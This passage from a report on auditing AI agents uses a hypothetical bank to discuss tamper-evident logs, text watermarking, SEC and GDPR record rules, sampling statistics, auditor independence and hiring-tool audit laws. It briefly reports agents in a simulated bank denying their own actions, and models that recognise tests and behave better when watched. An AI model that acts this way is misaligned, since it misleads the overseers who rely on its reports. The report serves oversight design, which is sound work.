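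Rhodes and Kang, of the software company AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype by editing, reordering and deleting entries and by inserting actions that the gateway had not approved. In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the checker rejected every altered record and no unaltered one. They note that this result follows from the design. The checker caught the unapproved actions because they appeared in the log, but an action taken with a stolen password might leave no entry to check.

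Keeping the record takes little time or storage. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per task, and a typical record of eight events took up 1.1 KB. At 10,000 tasks a day, six months of records, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, would take about 2 GB. Also storing the data the agent received could multiply that by 10 to 100, which a bank could still handle easily.

### What a perfect log can't show

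A log can be intact and still incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the system can protect only the events that reach it. If the bank's agent sends an email without going through the logger, every hash in the log will still be correct. A nightly comparison with the mail server's log would find that email. The comparison should also look for emails that appear only in the agent's log, because they may never have been sent.

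Data can also be false when it enters the log. Crosby and Wallach note that a dishonest source could submit garbage, which the log would preserve unchanged. The invented data that Colorado's benefits staff entered to get around their system's errors would have passed every integrity check. It helps if the log takes each fact from the system that produced it and records which system that was. Even then, the log will copy any errors in those systems, such as a wrong fee in the account system.

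A log also doesn't show why the model chose an action. The bank can record the agent's own explanation, but that is no more reliable than the reasons a judge model gives. Tests on paired files show how the agent tends to behave, but not why it made a particular decision. People's reasons are no easier to recover. According to Zhao and colleagues, even a complete set of records can't establish what an approver understood.

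### How auditable agents are today

Direct evidence on how well firms' agents keep records is scarce. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects for security flaws. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that don't check the input the model gives them.

The scan counts security flaws, not gaps in logs. The researchers argue that the two go together, because a system that doesn't check its inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is plausible, but the number of flaws doesn't establish how good a project's log is, or whether it has one. The raw count may also be too high. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate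 design, so the rate may not apply to the six projects. The scan also covered no commercial systems, and a bank's own agent could be much better or worse.

The paper's review of earlier approaches to agent safety and auditing found only two that protected records against undetected changes.

### Working out who wrote what without logs

Sometimes no log survives. If an employee pastes a report written by several agents into an email, for example, the copy no longer shows which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding that information in the text itself. As each agent writes, its own secret key makes some words slightly more likely. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score each stretch of text against each agent's pattern and look for the points where the best match changes.

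*Auditable Agents* reports that the method assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent in tests with four to six agents. In a harder test, which used transcripts of failed tasks with all the agents' names removed, it identified the agent responsible for the failure only 22–24% of the time. The alternatives managed at most about 4%, but the method is still too unreliable on such transcripts to support an ombudsman's finding against anyone.

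The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it needs access to the model's word probabilities, which a bank that rents its model may not have. It identifies who wrote a text, but it can't show whether an agent made a payment or whether the payment complied with a rule. The researchers tested it against accidental loss of information, not deliberate attempts to remove the hidden pattern. For the bank, the method is at most a backup for reports that leave its systems.

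### The SEC's choice between unalterable storage and an audit trail

US brokers already have a legal standard for trustworthy electronic records, SEC Rule 17a-4 (*Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). It requires them to keep copies of business communications for at least three years and some core financial records for six. Until 2023, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

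Brokers complained that they were running expensive WORM systems only to satisfy the rule. Their everyday systems held the same records in a more usable form, and SEC examiners normally asked for those versions unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) therefore allows brokers, as an alternative to WORM, to use a system that permits changes if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can recreate the original record.

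Some brokers wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome". An examiner can test compliance by picking an altered record and asking the broker to produce the original.

The trail must identify the person who changed a record "if applicable". The SEC added those words after a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make the changes. If an agent changes a record, the trail must show what changed and when, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to name the agent. A broker with several agents should still record which one made the change.

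The rule also covers only records that brokers must already keep, not drafts. If the example bank were a US broker, it would have to keep the email its agent sent and the employee's approval, but probably not the version that the control blocked. So it could comply fully and still be unable to show that the email it sent was a retry.

Neither option requires a broker to give hashes to an outsider. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the broker to have a senior executive or an independent third party promise to provide the records to regulators. This promise gives regulators access, but it doesn't prove that the records are genuine. WORM storage makes records much harder to change later, though an insider with physical access to the disks may be able to defeat systems that rely on software to prevent overwriting. WORM storage also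 can't stop someone from storing a false record.

### Keeping records while erasing personal data

The bank wants to keep the first draft of the blocked email in its log to show that its control worked, but the draft contains the account number of a customer whose data it has promised to erase. More generally, auditors would like every detail kept for as long as possible, while the GDPR requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

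The law resolves part of the conflict by letting a firm refuse to erase data that EU or member-state law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. A US record-keeping rule doesn't qualify, so a bank that operates in both the US and the EU can't refuse a European customer's erasure request by citing Rule 17a-4 alone. The exceptions also don't justify keeping the rest of the log.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't work out a solution. The most useful step for the bank is to keep personal data out of the chain by storing the email's text separately and putting its hash in the log entry. The bank can then delete the text without breaking the chain, because each link depends only on what is in the entry.

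The hash can still give information away. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone with a plain hash can try them all within minutes. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random number to the data before hashing it, keep that number with the text, and delete both together. Because the bank can't recall hashes once they leave, it should send outsiders only the latest hash for the log as a whole.

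Another option is encryption. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator reveal them one event at a time. If the bank also uses a separate key for each customer, it can make all of a customer's entries unreadable by destroying that customer's key and every backup of it. A regulator may want proof that the bank destroyed every copy.

When entries expire routinely, a firm can use Crosby and Wallach's tree to prove that it deleted only entries it was allowed to delete. In a test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the events and shrank the tree to 2.3% of its full size. The method suits fixed retention periods better than individual deletion requests, because the firm has to decide when it sets up the log which labels will govern deletion.

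Deletion by any method can make a rule impossible to check. Once the text of an email is gone, nobody can tell whether it disclosed an erased customer's details. The bank should run its checks before it deletes the text, and keep the result and the version of the rule it used for as long as someone could still bring a complaint.

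## Auditing from outside: who, how often and with what access

The example bank's controls all depend on its own choices of which rules to write, which agents to connect to the policy engine and which fields to log. If one of those choices was wrong, breaches can continue even when every control works as designed. An outside auditor can question the choices, although a yearly audit is slow and covers only part of the agents' work.

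One such choice is the wording of the rules. Colorado's benefits system applied its 900 wrong rules consistently, so comparing its decisions with the coded rules would have found no errors. An auditor can instead decide a few dozen cases by hand from the statute and check where the system's decisions differ.

An auditor can also look for agents that no control covers. A policy engine has no record of an agent that nobody connected to it, and departments that forget to connect an agent may also forget to report it. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). At the bank, an auditor can compare the bank's own list of agents with a separate list compiled from model suppliers' invoices, network traffic, and the accounts that software uses to log in.

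Insiders have the most difficulty establishing whether the bank is telling the truth. The people who run an agent usually also report on it, and they may lose a bonus or the project if the results are bad. More automation doesn't remove this doubt, because the bank runs the automation too. An auditor who takes records straight from the mail server can check what the staff have reported.

### An audit of the bank's agent in seven steps

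Suppose an auditor examines the customer-service agent's work in 2026. The audit might go like this:

1. Settle the scope. The auditor lists the duties, agents and dates to examine, along with the model version, tools and rules in force at each point. If the bank sets the scope alone, it might leave out the document search because another department runs it, although the duty on deal data depends on that search.
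2. Get access. The auditor copies the log directly from the log service, because an extract prepared by staff could omit entries. The auditor also needs the history of every rule, the records of the mail and payment systems, and a copy of the agent to test.
3. Draw a sample. The auditor picks actions at random from the whole year and reads each one along with the steps around it. The auditor judges each action against the law as well as the bank's rule.
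4. Replay the logged decisions. A program makes each decision again from the facts and the version of the rules in the log. If the answer differs, either the log is wrong or the engine was using another rule. A tamper-evident log helps to rule out later editing as the cause.
5. Plant test breaches. Without warning the staff, the auditor creates a fictitious customer who has refused marketing and a fictitious merger paper, then tries to get emails past the controls. All the emails go to addresses the auditor owns, so a failed control does no harm.
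6. Review rule changes and overrides. The auditor checks who approved each change and whether temporary limits have returned to their old values, which Citigroup's price limit never did. The auditor also looks at how fast people release held actions. An employee who releases 200 in an hour has spent 18 seconds on each.
7. Report. The auditor states how many actions the sample contained, how the auditor chose them, what the auditor could not examine and which configuration the findings apply to. The bank's board and its regulator should get the same text on the same day, so that managers can't soften it first.

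The replay covers every logged decision because a computer runs it. But it repeats any mistake in the rules, so the auditor still has to read files, and sampling matters mainly for choosing which files to read.

Even if the controls stop all 30 planted breaches, they could still be missing almost 10% of similar breaches. Recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a one-off test is weak evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary use. The auditor can avoid this second problem when testing the policy engine itself by sending it scripted tool calls without involving a model, because a fixed rule applies to test calls and real calls alike.

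### What different kinds of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the bank lets the auditor see, and the law may not specify what access the bank must give. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules on auditing hiring tools leave the auditor or a standards body to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor then has to negotiate access with the firm being audited.

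In the table, each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies and interviews | What the bank intends to do | Whether it does it |
| Conversations with customers | What the agent told people | Actions that the agent denied or never mentioned |
| Full action log and rule history | Whether logged actions followed the rules in force | Actions that went around the log |
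| Mail and payment records | Whether the log is complete for those systems | Weaknesses that have not yet led to a breach |
| A test copy of the agent and its controls | How they respond to new situations over many runs | Any difference between the copy and the live system |

The second row would have misled an auditor of Huyut's simulated bank, where agents sometimes denied their own actions. For the last row, the auditor can check that the test copy and the live agent use the same model version and that the hashes of their instructions and tools match.

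Wide access exposes customers' letters and account details to the auditor. The bank can limit this by having the auditor work inside the bank's systems and take away only results. If a vendor runs the agent, the bank has to secure the auditor's access in the contract, because the vendor has little reason to grant it later.

### How many actions an auditor has to read

If a share p of all actions are breaches, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains at least one is:

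1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a breach rate of 1%, an auditor who checks a sample of 60 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of finding at least one breach, and so is more likely than not to find none.

| Share of actions that are breaches | Chance that a sample of 60 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A sample of 60 with no breaches shows little more than that the breach rate is probably below 5%. At a rate just under 5%, an agent that sends 1,000 emails a day could still send almost 50 unlawful ones daily.

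These figures assume that every action is in the log, that each has the same chance of selection and that the log is much larger than the sample. They also assume that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the true breach rate is 1%, an auditor who recognises only half of breaches must check 598 actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. The formula doesn't apply to unequal treatment, which needs the statistical tests described earlier.

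How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. If a faulty update caused all of the year's breaches in one week of May, an auditor who read only October's log to save time would miss them, while a random sample from the whole year could catch some.

Auditors can reduce the work by sampling risky actions more heavily. In the earlier example of holding only high-risk calls, 2,000 of the 100,000 actions contain 80 of the 100 breaches. At that 4% breach rate, an auditor needs to read 74 high-risk actions for a 95% chance of finding a breach, compared with 2,995 actions drawn from the whole log. But a sample of only high-risk actions cannot include the other 20 breaches. To have the same chance of finding one of those, the auditor would need to read about 14,700 of the remaining actions.

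Finding a breach is also easier than measuring how common breaches are. If the auditor finds three breaches in a sample of 299, the best estimate of the breach rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

### Nine months from breach to report

Suppose the auditor examines each calendar year and reports at the end of the following March. The bank then learns of a 1 January breach almost 15 months after it happens and of a 31 December breach after three months, with an average delay of about nine months. If a fault starts in July and makes 1% of the agent's 1,000 daily emails unlawful, the bank will have sent about 2,700 unlawful emails by the time the report arrives.

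A firm that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum will have deleted those from the first half of the previous year before a January audit begins.

The bank can shorten the wait without paying for more reading by splitting the sample of 299 into four quarterly samples of about 75. At a breach rate of 1%, each sample has only a 53% chance of containing a breach, but a fault that persists has a 78% chance of showing up within two samples. The auditor could then report it within months, which is still too late to stop an email about a merger from being sent.

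### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

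Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose about half at random for a reformed scheme with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
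- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end, the engineers also rechecked plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

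| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Rechecks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the reformed scheme | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

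The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each part supports the others. For example, rechecks are less effective if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring them the next year.

Low audit fees were a warning sign in Gujarat. Plants that hired their own auditor paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. A bank's board could likewise compare its auditor's fee with the cost of a proper audit. If the fee wouldn't cover the hours needed to read 299 files, the auditor probably won't read them.

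A bank can't make a regulator assign its auditor, but it can copy parts of the scheme. Its board, rather than the team that runs the agent, can choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance for several years. A second firm can reread a random fifth of the files. For a sample of 299, that is 60 files, which gives a 95% chance of exposing an auditor who misjudged 5% of the sample.

### Audits that everyone can see coming

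To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to see what happened at 1,193 sites on the other five days.

The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the stakes were high, after a month in which the county's pollution had been above the yearly standard. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared at sites that stopped measuring. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

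Local governments may have helped. They were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

More frequent measurement seems to reduce the problem. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. The agency estimated in 1993 that daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measurement every sixth day.

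A bank could do something similar by adding reviewers or switching on stricter rules for the two weeks of an audit. Drawing the sample from the whole year's log largely prevents this, because staff don't know which days the auditor will read. Planted breaches and interviews still happen on particular days, so the auditor should choose those dates without telling the bank.

Sampling the log works only if the log has no gaps that hide problems. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined an air monitor in Jersey City and found that it took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They also tested more than 1,300 monitors across the US and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor of the bank should likewise list every period when the log service was down and check whether those periods coincide with complaints,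 faulty updates or unusually high volumes of email.

### What changed when China automated its monitors

When people misreport data, one remedy is to automate the reporting. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied China's switch to automated air monitors. They compared readings just before and just after the switch in each city, because the air was unlikely to change overnight. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. In the working paper, they add that under-reporting had been worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

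Automation made false reports harder but didn't end them. Some local officials sprayed water near the sensors or stuffed cotton into them. In 2016 the central government therefore took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose and paid the firms itself, much as in the Gujarat scheme.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then started giving other work to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a contract, the stations' pollution readings fell but satellite readings did not. By the paper's rough estimate, collusion in these cities undid 65–130% of what the reform had achieved.

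Yang (2026), in *Discussion of “Strategic Capture of Monitors”*, raises some doubts. The satellite data average over squares 10 km wide, so they could miss a real improvement close to a station, for instance if a polluter moved a few kilometres away. A city may also have ordinary reasons to hire a firm that already works there. Even if the contracts did buy lower readings, manipulation had become more expensive than when officials could tamper with the stations themselves. Yang also describes a proven case in the city of Linfen, where police detained 16 people, including staff of one of the six firms, over tampering that lowered readings by 30–50%.

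The bank therefore needs to do more than control who pays the audit fee. An auditor who also hopes to sell the bank consulting or software has a reason to be lenient, so the bank should rule out buying either from the auditor during the audit and for some time afterwards.

### How far evidence from pollution applies to software

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI agents. For example, the Gujarat results don't show that 80% of false audit reports on agents would disappear if someone else paid the auditors. The incentives are more likely to carry over, because a bank's auditor may also want to keep a client and its staff may also prepare for a known audit date.

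Software makes some of the problems easier. Gujarat's auditors had to visit a plant and take samples by hand, which gave them a reason to invent readings. Copying an agent's log takes almost no effort, and a program can replay a year of decisions. The auditor can also compare the agent's log with the mail server's log, which serves the same purpose as the rechecks and the satellites.

Other problems may be worse for AI agents than for air pollution. Whether a hardship refusal was fair depends on judgement, unlike whether a chimney exceeded its limit, so a lenient auditor can approve the refusal without writing anything false. An agent's log also contains only what the bank set it up to record, whereas an automated air monitor measures whatever is in the air around it. China's experience therefore supports automatic logging by a service that the agent's own team can't alter, with someone else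 checking what the log leaves out.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

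The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

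Few employers have published the audit reports and candidate notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

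For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. Some employers had posted their latest annual audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results.

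The audits were also missing data, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show that this missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's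 staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and algorithmic decisions were among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

New York's experience is stronger evidence against the way its law defines an audit than against audits in general. The Comptroller's review, itself an outside audit, found what the agency had missed. A bank that commissions an audit of its agent can avoid several of the law's flaws by agreeing in advance what counts as a failure, requiring the auditor to report how much data was missing, and keeping every earlier report.

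### Illinois and the developers of the models

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Cooley (2026).

Such a developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing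 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. These terms are stronger than those New York City's employers face, but the developer still hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

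The law concerns catastrophic risks from the models themselves and does not require anyone to audit a bank's agent. The developer has to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. The example bank could read the published report on its supplier for signs of weak internal controls, but the report won't show whether an agent built on that supplier's model emails customers without their consent.

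### What should trigger an audit between dates

A yearly audit can be out of date within a week if the supplier replaces the model. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish a new transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the audit remains yearly.

The bank doesn't need a full audit after every change. It can have the auditor recheck what the change could have affected.

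| Change | What the auditor rechecks |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same one | Planted breaches and test cases, with many runs of each |
| New tool | Whether every call goes through the policy engine, and whether the log records what the tool returns |
| New or changed rules | Recent decisions replayed under the old and new rules, with a person reading those that differ |
| New vendor | Access to logs, the power to block actions, and where customers' data goes |

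Some events should trigger a check even if nobody has changed the system. They include a serious breach, an unexplained gap in the log, and a sudden rise in the share of held actions that staff release.

The bank should write these triggers into its contract with the auditor. Otherwise, managers can decide each time whether a change is big enough to require an audit, just as New York's employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The bank's contract with the model's supplier should also require notice of updates, because the bank can't report a change it doesn't know about.

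Suppliers may update their models every few weeks, and calling in an auditor each time would be expensive. The auditor can instead approve a set of tests once, keep some of them secret and let the bank run the rest after each update. The bank sends the results to the auditor, who repeats a random fifth of the tests without warning, as the engineers did with the readings in Gujarat.
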